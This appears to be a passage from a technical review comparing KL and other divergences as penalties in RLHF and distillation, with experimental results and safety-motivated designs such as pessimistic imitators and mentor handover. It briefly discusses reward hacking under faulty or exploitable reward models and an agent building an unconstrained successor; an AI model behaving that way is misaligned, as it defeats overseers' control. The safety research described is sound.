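The reason is the same as for a total variation penalty. The penalty on added probability is the same whichever action receives it, so the agent does best to put all of it on optimal actions. Under a KL penalty, every response with a sufficiently good reward becomes more likely, even if it is not optimal.

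Cohen and colleagues focus on cases where reward-optimal behaviour is harmful, so they conclude that KL is a better regularizer than total variation. If the reference policy never commits a harmful act and the faulty reward is highest for that act, a total variation limit of 0.1 allows the agent to commit it 10% of the time. Any finite limit on reverse KL rules the act out.

KL's advantage over total variation depends on the reference giving the act exactly zero probability, which language models rarely do. If the reference commits an act one time in a million, a KL limit of 2.3 nats lets the policy commit it 20% of the time, while the total variation limit allows only 10%. Chi-squared and Rényi divergence of order infinity rule out the same acts as KL and restrict rare ones more tightly. Theorem 2 is therefore a good argument against total variation, but not for choosing KL over these other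 two divergences.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues would keep the KL penalty and change the imitator. They use the imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which ranks its models of the demonstrator from most to least probable. It keeps a model if that model's weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and the models ranked above it. The imitator then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator queries the demonstrator, who chooses the action.

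Suppose two models of a driver remain. One gives braking a probability of 0.6 and steering 0.4. The other gives braking 0.5, steering 0.3 and accelerating 0.2. The imitator brakes with probability 0.5, steers with probability 0.3, never accelerates on its own, and asks for help with probability 0.2.

If the true demonstrator is among the remaining models, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. Lowering the reference's probabilities can only raise reverse KL, so

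KL(agent||trusted) ≤ KL(agent||imitator).

A budget measured against the imitator therefore also applies to the trusted people, without requiring a triangle inequality. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true demonstrator, the demonstrator remains a candidate forever with probability at least 1 − δ.

The same argument works for chi-squared and Rényi divergence, because lowering the reference's probabilities can't reduce these divergences either. A quantilizer that caps its probability ratio against this imitator would keep its cost bound relative to the trusted people, provided that asking for help is harmless. The argument fails for total variation, because lowering the reference's probabilities can reduce it.

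The main cost is the need for a person to answer questions. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that if you cube the probability of asking at each step and add up the results, the expected total is at most

(number of actions) × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12),

where w is the prior weight of the true demonstrator. Asking therefore becomes rarer, but it may never stop. An imitator that asks with probability 1/√t at step t has a finite total, yet it asks about 2,000 times in the first million steps. The bound itself can be enormous. With two actions, w at one in a thousand and α at 0.00001, it is about 5 × 10¹⁹, which would allow the imitator to ask at every step for longer than any real deployment.

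A toy example went much better. The imitator learned to make restaurant recommendations for three fussy clients by watching a travel agent, and it started with about half a million models of how the agent chooses. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, about 4% of the recommendations, and no client ever quit.

The guarantee also assumes that one of the imitator's models is exactly right, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede is often unrealistic for models of people. They give no general advice on how to estimate w, which the designer needs to set α. If the models disagree a lot, the imitator assigns so little probability to every action that no policy has a small KL from it, so the agent must be allowed to decline to act. Nobody has a practical way to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues say an ensemble of models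 might be a step towards one, but are reluctant to rely on it where a catastrophe is possible.

### When the imitator is too sure of itself

Robotics research gives another reason for doubt about ensembles. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found that neural networks trained to imitate experts became more confident in situations the experts had never visited, where they should have been less so. For policies with normally distributed actions, reverse KL includes the term

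(agent's mean − reference's mean)² / (2 × reference's variance).

If the reference's standard deviation shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01, this term becomes 100 times larger. The penalty then forces the agent to copy what is often a bad guess, and training becomes unstable.

Rudner and colleagues replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data. They tested it on a simulated robot hand opening a door, where every reference had the same average actions and only the uncertainty differed. Those average actions alone succeeded about 80% of the time. Agents trained with the Gaussian process's uncertainty reached nearly 100%, while those trained with uncertainty from ensembles or other neural network methods reached at most 20%. A pessimistic imitator made from an ensemble relies on its members disagreeing in new situations, but the members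 of these ensembles didn't reliably disagree.

The Gaussian process makes the penalty looser in unfamiliar situations, where, by Theorem 1, a loose penalty is dangerous. That is reasonable for a simulated hand, which can explore safely. An agent that might do irreversible harm needs a reference that is uncertain in new situations, and needs to respond to that uncertainty by stopping or asking.

### Other ways to use uncertainty

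*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses the open-mindedness that causes the problem in Theorem 1 as a safeguard. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L. After a simple unprecedented event, a Bayesian agent can't rule out that every later reward will be −L. If it assigns this probability p, its expected reward is at most 1 − (L + 1)p, and a trusted mentor takes over whenever the expected reward falls to −1 or below. If p is one in a million, an L of two million is enough to trigger the handover.

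The method uses no KL penalty. For a large enough L, the agent provably never causes a given simple event before a mentor has. But each extra bit in the event's description doubles the required L, and the bound on how often mentors must step in for safety grows in proportion to L. The ideal agent isn't computable, and it avoids good new things along with bad ones. It might also build a successor without these constraints, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

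*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that asks a mentor for help when the current state is unlike any it has learned about. Its average shortfall against the mentor and its rate of asking both go to zero, even when some mistakes are permanent. The algorithm needs a measure of similarity between states, and learning can be very slow when states have many dimensions. With ten dimensions, halving the bound on the average shortfall takes about four million times as many steps.

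The algorithm in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) is a more practical relative of the pessimistic imitator. It draws a response from one of several models and accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign it, divided by the average over all the models. If s is 2 and three models assign a response probabilities of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.2, the algorithm accepts it 1.5% of the time. After R rejections it returns no answer. The chance of a harmful response is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models, even if nobody knows which models those are. Like a quantilizer's guarantee, this one bounds a probability ratio.

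In a small test with 30 image prompts, one of three sources hid a credit card number in its pictures. The algorithm never returned one of those pictures, and with R set to 4, it always gave an answer. The test was easy because the bad source gave zero probability to every picture except its own. Kalai and colleagues warn that the output distributions of even harmless language models may overlap very little on long texts, in which case the algorithm nearly always declines to answer.

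Designers can also build caution into the reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that agents did much better with a KL penalty when the reward model was ordinary, but better without one when it was deliberately pessimistic. The comparison measured win rates, which are weak evidence of what an agent would do after an unprecedented event.

Some readers question whether staying close to human behaviour is the right goal. In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objects that the plan works only until you want an AI to do something you couldn't do yourself. Another says that people can judge a wider range of outcomes than behaviours. For example, you might reward an AI for curing malaria even if its steps looked nothing like yours. Cohen and colleagues accept part of this criticism, since they aim for "non-catastrophic,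 decently-superhuman performance" and say that avoiding radically inhuman behaviour could limit what an AI achieves.

A third commenter compares the silent teacher to adversarial examples, images changed slightly to fool a classifier, and suggests applying the KL penalty to high-level summaries of a response as well as to its tokens. A conversation full of empty turns would look odd in summary even if each token added little to the penalty. The commenter notes that someone would have to test whether summaries of good but unusual responses are any more probable.

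## Experiments that change the divergence in reinforcement learning

The direct way to test whether another divergence works better than KL is to train the same model several times, changing only the penalty. Researchers have done this mostly on maths and database problems, where a program can check the answers, and their results conflict.

### f-DPO

In 2023 Wang, Jiang and colleagues proposed f-DPO, in *Beyond Reverse KL*, which extends direct preference optimization to other f-divergences. Solving the earlier condition for the best policy under a smooth f gives

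P*(y) = Q(y) (f′)⁻¹( (r(y) − λ)/β ),

where (f′)⁻¹ is the inverse of the derivative of f. As before, the normalizing constant λ cancels when people compare two responses to the same prompt:

Pr(y₁ preferred) = σ( β f′(P*(y₁)/Q(y₁)) − β f′(P*(y₂)/Q(y₂)) ).

Setting f(t) = t log t gives ordinary direct preference optimization. For forward KL, f′(t) = −1/t, and the best policy is βQ(y)/(λ − r(y)).

This formula has no exponential, yet it can give a harmful act more probability than reverse KL does. In the earlier example, the reference commits a harmful act with probability 0.0001 and a faulty reward model gives only that act a reward of 1. With β = 1, the best policy commits the act with probability 0.00027 under reverse KL, 0.01 under forward KL and 0.84 under Jensen-Shannon. With β = 0.1, the probabilities are 0.69, 0.90 and nearly 1. Part of the difference is due to scale, since Jensen-Shannon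 divergence never exceeds ln 2 and so needs a larger β to restrain the policy as much. An experiment that swaps the divergence without retuning β therefore changes both the strength and the shape of the penalty.

f-DPO learns from a fixed set of recorded preferences. In the newer experiments, the model keeps generating answers during training and receives a reward for each one.

### DPH-RL

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives a model a reward of 1 for an answer that passes an automatic check and 0 for any other. Researchers measure its effect with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of the model's k answers is right. Training usually raises pass@1 but often lowers pass@k when k is large, because the model stops producing its less common solutions.

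*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of this loss to reverse KL, because it penalizes a model only slightly for dropping a solution. The paper's method, DPH-RL, starts by having the initial model answer each training problem eight times. Problems it gets right at least six times (for Llama models) or seven times (for Qwen models) go into an easy set. On the remaining problems, training maximizes the reward with no penalty. On the easy set, training uses no reward and only penalizes the model for moving away from the initial model's correct answers. With forward KL, that penalty amounts to supervised training on those answers.

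They compared this with DAPO, a popular algorithm that has no KL penalty, and with a version that adds reverse KL. In the main experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the BIRD dataset to write database queries, then tested it on BIRD, on a second database benchmark, Spider, and on maths. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Penalty | BIRD, one try | BIRD, 16 tries | Spider, one try | Spider, 16 tries | Maths, 8 to 64 tries |
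|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| None (DAPO) | 60.0 | 69.0 | 71.1 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

On BIRD, the two directions of KL gave almost the same results. On tasks that the model hadn't trained on, forward KL preserved far more of the original ability than reverse KL did. None of the four trained models matched the original model on BIRD with 16 tries.

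Training on maths gave similar results. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, single answers averaged 40.6% accuracy with reverse KL, 41.4% with forward KL and 42.3% with Jensen-Shannon. With 8 to 64 tries, the scores were 68.0%, 70.4% and 70.7%. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on BIRD reached 81.9% with Jensen-Shannon and 79.2% with DAPO, given 16 tries, but Li and colleagues report no reverse KL run at that size.

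These comparisons change both the divergence and the set of problems that receive the penalty. The reverse KL run applied both reward and penalty to all 8,958 training problems, while the forward KL and Jensen-Shannon runs applied the penalty only to the 2,248 easy ones. Two further experiments help separate these effects.

One experiment used α-divergences, a family that runs from reverse KL to forward KL, and kept the same penalty weight and division into easy and hard problems. Across four settings from near reverse KL to forward KL, the 16-try score rose from 69.1 to 69.8, 70.4 and 71.6 on BIRD, and from 80.1 to 82.5, 83.6 and 85.7 on Spider. The one-try score on BIRD stayed between 60.1 and 60.8. This is the best evidence in the paper that the direction of the KL divergence itself matters. But the setting nearest to reverse KL scored 57.9 on maths, far above the reverse KL baseline's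 48.5, so most of the baseline's deficit on maths probably came from other differences, such as applying the penalty to every problem.

The other experiment applied both the reward and the Jensen-Shannon penalty to all the data. The 16-try score on BIRD rose to 76.6, above the untrained model's, but the one-try score fell to 57.4, the lowest of any trained model in the table. Li and colleagues suspect that the model learned to copy the one correct answer stored for each problem. So raising both scores depended on where they applied the penalty as well as on which divergence they chose.

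### Forward KL for exploration

Deng, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration*, chose forward KL for nearly the opposite reason to Li and colleagues, who wanted to stop a model from dropping what the reference does. Deng and colleagues wanted to let the model do things that the reference almost never does. Forward KL can serve both purposes because it penalizes a model heavily for dropping an old solution but only lightly for adding a new one.

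They also reward entropy, which encourages varied answers. If entropy has weight b, a response with reward r that the reference never gives has probability proportional to exp(r/b) under forward KL and probability zero under reverse KL. With real language models, the difference is one of degree.

They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on about 8,000 of the harder problems from a standard maths dataset. They then gave each model 1,024 tries at every question in the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students.

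| Penalty | 3B, 2024 | 3B, 2025 | 7B, 2024 | 7B, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.6% | 60.0% | 77.7% | 64.6% |
| Reverse KL | 65.6% | 64.6% | 74.4% | 65.7% |
| Forward KL and entropy | 66.1% | 70.6% | 68.8% | 80.0% |
| The same, with an adjusted reference | 63.0% | 65.3% | 80.9% | 71.4% |

The adjusted reference is flatter for answers that earned a low reward, which lets the model try something else. Without that adjustment, forward KL beat reverse KL in three of the four comparisons, but in the fourth it left the model worse than before training. The two tests have 30 and 29 questions, so one question is worth more than 3 percentage points. The reverse KL baseline also had no entropy bonus, and the bonus alone might explain some of the gains. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their method's advantage shrinks when the model gets only a few tries.

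### Two results in favour of reverse KL

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changes how the KL penalty is assigned to tokens. GRPO, the algorithm that DAPO modifies, samples several answers to each problem and rewards each answer according to how it compares with the rest. Its usual KL term penalizes each token only for its own departure from the reference, even though an early token also affects how far the later text departs. The new method penalizes each token for the total departure from that token onward.

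One paper compared forward and reverse KL on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using about 12,000 maths problems and a fixed reference. With 16 tries, reverse KL solved more problems on five of six test sets. Its average score was 52.4%, compared with 47.8% for forward KL and 49.5% for ordinary GRPO with no penalty. The paper suggests that forward KL kept the model's answers more random than is useful for maths.

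Those runs estimated KL with a formula that is never negative, so the future part of the penalty always pushed the same way. When Yao and colleagues centred the penalty by subtracting an average, the gap between forward and reverse KL shrank to 1.5 points. Reverse KL's score on the MATH500 test set fell from 84.8% to 68.3%, a larger change than switching between forward and reverse KL had made. Their error ranges come from resampling a model's answers, so they don't show how much the scores would vary if the training were repeated.

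He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, used two penalties. One keeps the model close to the initial model, as in ordinary RLHF, and the other keeps it close to the last policy, meaning the model from the previous training step. With L as the last policy and w between 0 and 1, the objective is

E_P[advantage] − β ( w KL(P||Q) + (1 − w) KL(P||L) ),

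where the advantage is how much better a response is than the last policy's average. The two penalties are equivalent to a single reverse KL penalty towards a blend of the two models, proportional to Q^w × L^(1−w). As training improves L, the blend moves towards responses with higher rewards.

They used this objective with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for RLHF, to make Qwen2-7B more helpful. A larger model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, scored the smaller model's responses from 1 to 10. With reverse KL for both penalties, the average score was 9.52, compared with 9.07 for ordinary PPO. When they switched only the penalty towards the last policy to forward KL, training was steadier over three runs but ended with a lower reward. They conclude that forward KL made the model too cautious.

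In this comparison, the paper's formula subtracts (L/P) log(L/P), multiplied by the penalty's weight, from each token's reward. That quantity averages to the forward KL, but including it in the reward doesn't reduce the forward KL. For example, if a token's probability has fallen from L = 0.5 to P = 0.4, the formula subtracts 0.28 times the weight from its reward. Training then pushes the probability down further, whereas a true forward KL penalty would pull it back up. If the code follows the formula, the result is weak evidence against forward KL.

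### Why binary rewards lead to concentration

When the reward is either 0 or 1, any model that is always right gets the maximum, whether it gives a thousand different correct answers or repeats one. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, argues that the best of these models is the "filtered model", F, the initial model with every wrong answer removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up. F keeps the initial model's mix of correct answers.

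In theory, as β goes to zero, the best policy under the usual reverse KL penalty towards the initial model approaches F in both total variation and forward KL, so the optimum is not a model that repeats one answer.

However, nobody can train a language model by minimizing its reverse KL to F. F gives wrong answers zero probability and a language model always gives them some, so the divergence is infinite. This is true even for a nearly perfect model, so improving the model doesn't reduce the divergence. KL(F||P) avoids this problem because it averages only over correct answers.

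Training therefore has to use the penalty towards the initial model and make β small to get high accuracy. Under that objective, one model beats another if

(its advantage in accuracy) − β × (its extra KL from the initial model)

is positive. As β shrinks, even a slight advantage in accuracy outweighs any difference in KL. That would be harmless if the network could represent F, but F may require it to coordinate its choices across a whole response in ways that it can't. Memorizing a few correct answers is much easier, so the most accurate models within reach are often ones that repeat themselves. Dymetman presents this as a prediction about how training tends to go, not as a theorem.

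In a toy example of this, a model generates three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and the answer is correct if the first and last match. Nine of the 27 possible answers are correct, and the initial model produces one of them 35% of the time. In the trained model, each symbol depends only on the one before it, so the last symbol can't depend directly on the first. With β = 0.2, the trained model puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. With β = 0.1, it puts 97% on 000 alone. Minimizing forward KL to F gives a model that still produces all nine correct answers but is correct only 39% of the time. In this example, neither direction gives both accuracy and variety.

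Limited capacity isn't the only cause of collapse. When Dymetman used a model that could represent F exactly, training with a small β still led to collapse. Starting from a model already trained with a larger β substantially reduced the collapse.

Kruszewski and colleagues (2026) trained language models to minimize various α-divergences from the filtered model. According to Dymetman, a co-author, settings closer to forward KL gave more diversity, and the settings together showed a trade-off between precision and coverage. DPH-RL with forward KL is closely related, because on the easy problems it trains the model only on the initial model's correct answers.

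### Why the results disagree

| Study | Model size | Penalty is towards | What they scored | Better direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 7B and 8B | The initial model, on easy problems only for forward KL | One try, and up to 64 | Forward |
| Deng and colleagues | 3B and 7B | The initial model, updated between rounds | 1,024 tries | Forward, in three of four tests |
| Yao and colleagues | 1.7B | A fixed reference | 16 tries | Reverse, on five of six tests |
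| He and colleagues | 7B | The last policy, for the penalty that changed | Average reward | Reverse |

The choice of reference helps to explain He and colleagues' result. Forward KL helps preserve behaviours the reference still has, but the previous policy may already have lost much of the initial model's variety. Suppose a correct but unusual solution starts with a probability of 0.1, which halves in each of ten rounds. The forward KL from each policy to the next is at most 0.021 nats, and the ten values sum to only 0.04 nats. The forward KL from the initial model to the final one is 0.60 nats. A penalty towards the previous policy would therefore do little to preserve the solution, whichever direction it used. He and colleagues also measured average reward, which doesn't register lost variety.

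Scoring many tries should favour forward KL, and it did in experiments by Li and colleagues and by Deng and colleagues. But Yao and colleagues scored 16 tries and found reverse KL better, so the number of tries can't fully explain which divergence does better.

A more likely reason is that Yao and colleagues penalized departures from the entire reference, including its wrong answers, whereas Li and colleagues kept only correct answers. Suppose the initial model solves a problem 10% of the time. Raising that to 99% requires at least 2.2 nats of reverse KL or 3.8 nats of forward KL. Raising it to 99.99% requires 2.3 nats of reverse KL but 8.0 of forward KL, and forward KL grows without limit as accuracy approaches 100%. Forward KL towards an unfiltered reference therefore penalizes a model for eliminating its mistakes, which fits Yao and colleagues' observation that their forward KL runs stayed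 too random.

Model size might also matter, since the clearest result for reverse KL comes from the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters. Yao and colleagues suspect that this model was already close to its limit on these problems. But the evidence from larger models is inconsistent. Deng and colleagues used the same method at two model sizes, and forward KL had both its biggest gain over reverse KL and its only loss to it in the larger model.

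The length of training explains less. Deng and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps of 512 problems, or about six passes through its training data. Li and colleagues made four passes for database queries and eight for maths, and He and colleagues made two for helpfulness. Length can still affect what a study finds. When Li and colleagues used reverse KL, the model's score on Spider with eight tries fell gradually during training, so a shorter run would have made reverse KL look better.

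The same β can also have different effects on different models. By Dymetman's formula, if the initial model is right 10% of the time, the best policy is right 90% of the time with a β of 0.23. If the initial model is right half the time, reaching 90% takes a β of about 0.46. A β that suits one model may therefore constrain another too much or too little, and one direction of the KL divergence can look worse than the other simply because its β was badly chosen.

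Reverse KL seems to be a partial and unreliable protection against collapse rather than its cause. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) trained a small transformer to find routes through a network of 100 points. Without a penalty, its routes kept getting less varied even after it solved every training problem. A reverse KL penalty preserved some variety but reduced accuracy. In the database experiments, reverse KL also gave higher 16-try scores than no penalty, but it gave lower scores on maths, which the model hadn't trained on.

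### Wasserstein penalties

Na and colleagues, who gave the earlier example of "cat", "kitten" and "table", propose a Wasserstein penalty for RLHF that takes account of what words mean, unlike any of the penalties in the experiments above.

A KL limit loose enough to allow a change of style also allows a switch to cheating. A Wasserstein penalty could help if the distances between words reflect their meaning, because it can penalize rephrasing only slightly while limiting changes in content more tightly.

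The penalty also takes more work to compute than KL, because the trainer has to find the most efficient way to turn one next-token distribution into the other. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens has 22.5 billion ordered pairs, and the trainer would have to repeat the calculation at every position. Considering only the 100 most likely tokens reduces this to 10,000 pairs but leaves out the rare tokens that matter most for unlikely disasters.

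Similar words can also have very different consequences. "5 mg" and "50 mg" are close in meaning by most measures, but confusing them could kill a patient. None of the four studies in the table tested a Wasserstein penalty, so they offer no evidence about whether it would preserve variety better than forward KL or Jensen-Shannon.

### Reward hacking and safety

None of the four studies measured how changing the direction of KL affects reward hacking or safety. Three of them scored answers to maths or database problems with automatic checks, which leave much less room for hacking than a learned reward does. Deng and colleagues chose such checks for that reason. Li and colleagues' closest measure of side effects was a maths test of their database models, which can show forgetting but not reward hacking.

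He et al. tested safety, but only with both penalties in reverse form. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, their main method's answers beat the initial model's on 85.8% of harmlessness prompts, about the same as GRPO's 85.5%. When they removed the penalty for moving away from the initial model and kept only the one for moving away from the last policy, responses became needlessly long and 8% didn't end properly. They interpret this as reward hacking. The result suggests that staying close to the last policy doesn't replace staying close to the initial model.

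Their test of forward KL used only the helpfulness task. The same AI model supplied the reward and judged the result, so the trained model could have raised its score by learning to exploit that judge. The theory gives some reason for concern. In the example of the faulty reward model, forward KL with β = 1 makes the harmful act about 37 times as likely as reverse KL does. A maths benchmark would not reveal such a difference.

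## Experiments that change the divergence in distillation

In distillation, the student is trained to match the teacher's next-token distribution, so there is no reward model to exploit. A student that could match this distribution exactly would end up the same under either direction of KL. But most students are smaller than their teachers and can't, so the choice of divergence affects which of the teacher's behaviors they learn.

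In 2006 Cristian Buciluă and colleagues used a large model to generate training data for a small one. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean trained a student model to match its teacher's whole output distribution by minimizing forward KL. Swift and Psounis (2026) explain in *KDFP* that some researchers later turned to reverse KL for text because a student trained to cover everything its teacher might write can produce varied nonsense. MiniLLM, a 2024 method by Yuxian Gu and colleagues, minimizes reverse KL.

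MiniLLM also had the student write the training text. A student that learns only from its teacher's text gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student writes a response and the teacher supplies next-token probabilities at each position. Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues published another version in 2024, generalized knowledge distillation (GKD), which can mix student and teacher text and use several divergences. On-policy distillation is now standard, partly because it takes little compute. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Jin, Min and colleagues, 2026) cites results in which it matched reinforcement learning on maths with a tenth of the compute.

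### Which text, and which divergence

The move from Hinton's method to MiniLLM changed both the training text and the divergence. When the objective is the KL between whole responses, choosing the divergence also determines the text, because the chain rule averages the per-token forward KL over the teacher's text and the per-token reverse KL over the student's.

A trainer can choose the direction of the KL divergence separately from the source of the training text, because the teacher's and student's next-token distributions can be compared in either direction at any position in any text. The usual on-policy method updates the student's next-token probabilities on text the student has just written, but doesn't account for how the update will change what the student writes next time. It therefore doesn't minimize reverse KL between whole responses.

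*Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2026) tested all four combinations by distilling larger Qwen3 models into one with 0.6 billion parameters, using maths problems. The table gives results on the MATH500 test for a teacher with 4 billion parameters and training responses of up to 4,096 tokens.

| Text written by | Divergence | One try | Any of three tries | Average length in tokens |
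|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Forward KL | 46.4% | 60.7% | 2,031 |
| Student | Reverse KL | 47.4% | 60.0% | 8,189 |
| Teacher | Forward KL | 42.1% | 57.1% | 6,257 |
| Teacher | Reverse KL | 43.5% | 56.1% | 7,951 |

Training on the student's own text helped under both divergences. Reverse KL gave slightly better results when the student had one try at each answer, but forward KL did better with three. The student trained with reverse KL on its own text had almost stopped finishing its answers within the 8,192-token limit.

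### Why forward KL leaves a student less certain

Zucchet and Linderman prove an exact result about forward KL. A language model gives each token v a score z(v) and turns the scores into probabilities, S(v) = exp(z(v))/Z. Suppose training has reached a minimum of the average forward KL from the teacher, T. Multiplying every score by a number slightly above or below 1 then can't reduce the loss, so its derivative in that direction must be zero. The derivative is

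(average of z over tokens from S) − (average of z over tokens from T),

and the two averages must therefore be equal. Since log S(v) is z(v) minus a constant, the average of −log S is also the same under both models. Under the student it is the student's entropy. Under the teacher it is the cross-entropy, which equals the teacher's entropy plus the forward KL. So

entropy(student) = entropy(teacher) + KL(teacher||student).

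In the earlier example with two peaks, the teacher's distribution was (0.6, 0.000001, 0.4) and the best forward fit was (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The teacher's entropy is 0.67 nats, the forward KL is 0.28, and the student's entropy is 0.95.

The identity holds on average over contexts, so a student can still be more certain than its teacher in some of them. The identity also compares the student only with the teacher, so the student can still become more certain during training. If the teacher is much more certain than the untrained student, forward KL will lower the student's entropy, but not to the teacher's level.

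Pretraining is a special case in which the "teacher" is the distribution behind the training data. The identity then implies that a fully trained model's entropy should equal its training loss. Zucchet and Linderman found a close match in the OLMo 2 models (1 to 32 billion parameters) and the Pythia models, even though developers usually stop pretraining before it converges. After supervised fine-tuning, the match held on the fine-tuning data but no longer on the pretraining data. The match in pretraining implies that an imperfect pretrained model gives too much probability, on average, to text the data wouldn't contain.

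### Reverse KL, and the steps in between

Reverse KL has no such identity. The same argument about multiplying the scores shows only that, over the student's samples, the student's log-probabilities vary no more than the teacher's. In the two-peak example, the reverse fit has an entropy of about 0.02 nats, far below the teacher's 0.67.

A very diffuse teacher is an exception, and in that limit Zucchet and Linderman can calculate what happens. Their small simulated model has h adjustable directions in which to fit n contexts. When the teacher is close to uniform over d tokens, forward KL, reverse KL and the divergences between them all reduce to the same least-squares problem, and the student's entropy exceeds the teacher's by

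(1 − h/n) × (ln d − entropy(teacher)).

With 128 directions and 2,048 contexts, the student loses 94% of the little structure the teacher had. This limit does not predict where reverse KL switches from lowering entropy to raising it, which was found by simulation.

Trainers often use a compromise, the generalized Jensen-Shannon divergence. It compares both models with a mixture m = λT + (1 − λ)S:

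λ KL(T||m) + (1 − λ) KL(S||m).

After rescaling, the divergence approaches forward KL as λ goes to 0 and reverse KL as λ goes to 1. Early in training, raising λ gradually lowered the simulated student's entropy. Once the student had converged, raising λ made little difference until a certain point, where entropy dropped abruptly. The position of the drop depends on how hard the task is. Longer training on a real model with 0.6 billion parameters suggested the same pattern. Entropy ended far above its starting value with λ = 0 and below it with λ = 0.25 or more. This experiment covered only five values of λ, with one run each, so the change could be steep but continuous.

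### What makes on-policy students so certain

Jin and colleagues measured how much variety an on-policy student lost. The teacher was highly uncertain about the next token (an entropy of at least 1) at 18.5% of positions, but the student was at only 6.8%. They attribute this to reverse KL, but the student also learned from its own text, which might have reinforced the phrases it already used most.

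Zucchet and Linderman tested whether the low entropy of on-policy students comes from training on the student's own text or from reverse KL. They used three Qwen3 teachers, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and one student with 0.6 billion. They tried every combination of teacher, text source and KL direction, for a total of twelve runs. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, for every teacher and both kinds of text. Training on the student's own text raised entropy slightly, with an effect two to three times smaller than that of KL direction. So the low entropy comes from reverse KL, and on-policy text slightly counteracts it. Each combination was run only once, but the pattern was the same for all three teachers, and Zhao and colleagues also found that KL direction had a much larger effect than text source.

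The effect compounds in self-distillation, where the teacher is the student itself with extra help, such as a correct solution in its prompt. This help makes the teacher more certain than the student, so a student that copies it becomes more certain too, and so does the next teacher. When Zucchet and Linderman trained a 7-billion-parameter model on chemistry questions this way, entropy collapsed under reverse KL but stayed stable at the halfway setting, λ = 0.5. They also point out that one well-known self-distillation paper describes its loss as reverse KL although its code uses forward KL.

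### Reverse KL and the learning rate

Zhao and colleagues found that reverse KL gave better single answers than forward KL, by an average of 3.7 percentage points after training on 128-token responses and 1.2 points after training on 4,096-token responses. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, found nearly the opposite when they distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama models into 1-billion-parameter students on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions. Forward KL scored 71–73% whether the training text was on-policy or off-policy and at both learning rates tested, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%.

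The gradients explain why reverse KL is less reliable. The derivative of each divergence with respect to the student's score for token v is

forward KL: S(v) − T(v),

reverse KL: S(v) × ( log( S(v)/T(v) ) − KL(S||T) ).

The forward derivative always lies between −1 and 1, while the reverse derivative can be tiny or very large. Suppose a teacher begins half of its replies to a dangerous request with "Sorry", and the student does so once in 10,000. If only one other token is possible, forward KL pushes the student's score for "Sorry" up with a strength of 0.5, and reverse KL with a strength of 0.0009. If the student instead gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the teacher gives it one in a billion, forward KL pushes the score down with a strength of 0.1 and reverse KL with a strength of 1.7. The reverse KL push keeps growing as the teacher's probability shrinks. Such large, erratic updates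 can ruin a training run if the learning rate is high.

That probably explains the disagreement. Zhao and colleagues used a learning rate one-twentieth of the lower rate in the Llama experiments. In self-distillation on school maths problems, Zucchet and Linderman likewise found that at a learning rate where forward KL still improved the model, reverse KL made it worse. When Piskorz and colleagues trained on longer maths answers at their lower rate, reverse KL on student text performed best, although they ran each setting only once.

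They also varied the text gradually, from strongly favouring the teacher's choices to strongly favouring the student's. On an arithmetic puzzle, students trained with forward KL scored above 80% throughout, while those trained with reverse KL did much better when the text was closer to the student's. Under both divergences, students trained on student text scored 10 to 15% higher on a harder version of the puzzle. Forgetting of other skills depended mainly on the learning rate and hardly at all on the text.

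### Reinforcement learning after distillation

Developers often distil a model and then train the student with reinforcement learning, which can only reward answers the student sometimes gives. A student whose answers vary little may therefore be a poor starting point, even if its initial answers are good.

Zhao and colleagues trained their students for 1,000 steps using reinforcement learning with automatic checks. The student distilled with reverse KL on its own text started at about 45% on MATH500 and fell to about 36%. The forward-KL student started at about 40% and rose to about 45%. With an 8-billion-parameter teacher and short training responses, the reverse-KL student again started ahead, but both ended near 36%.

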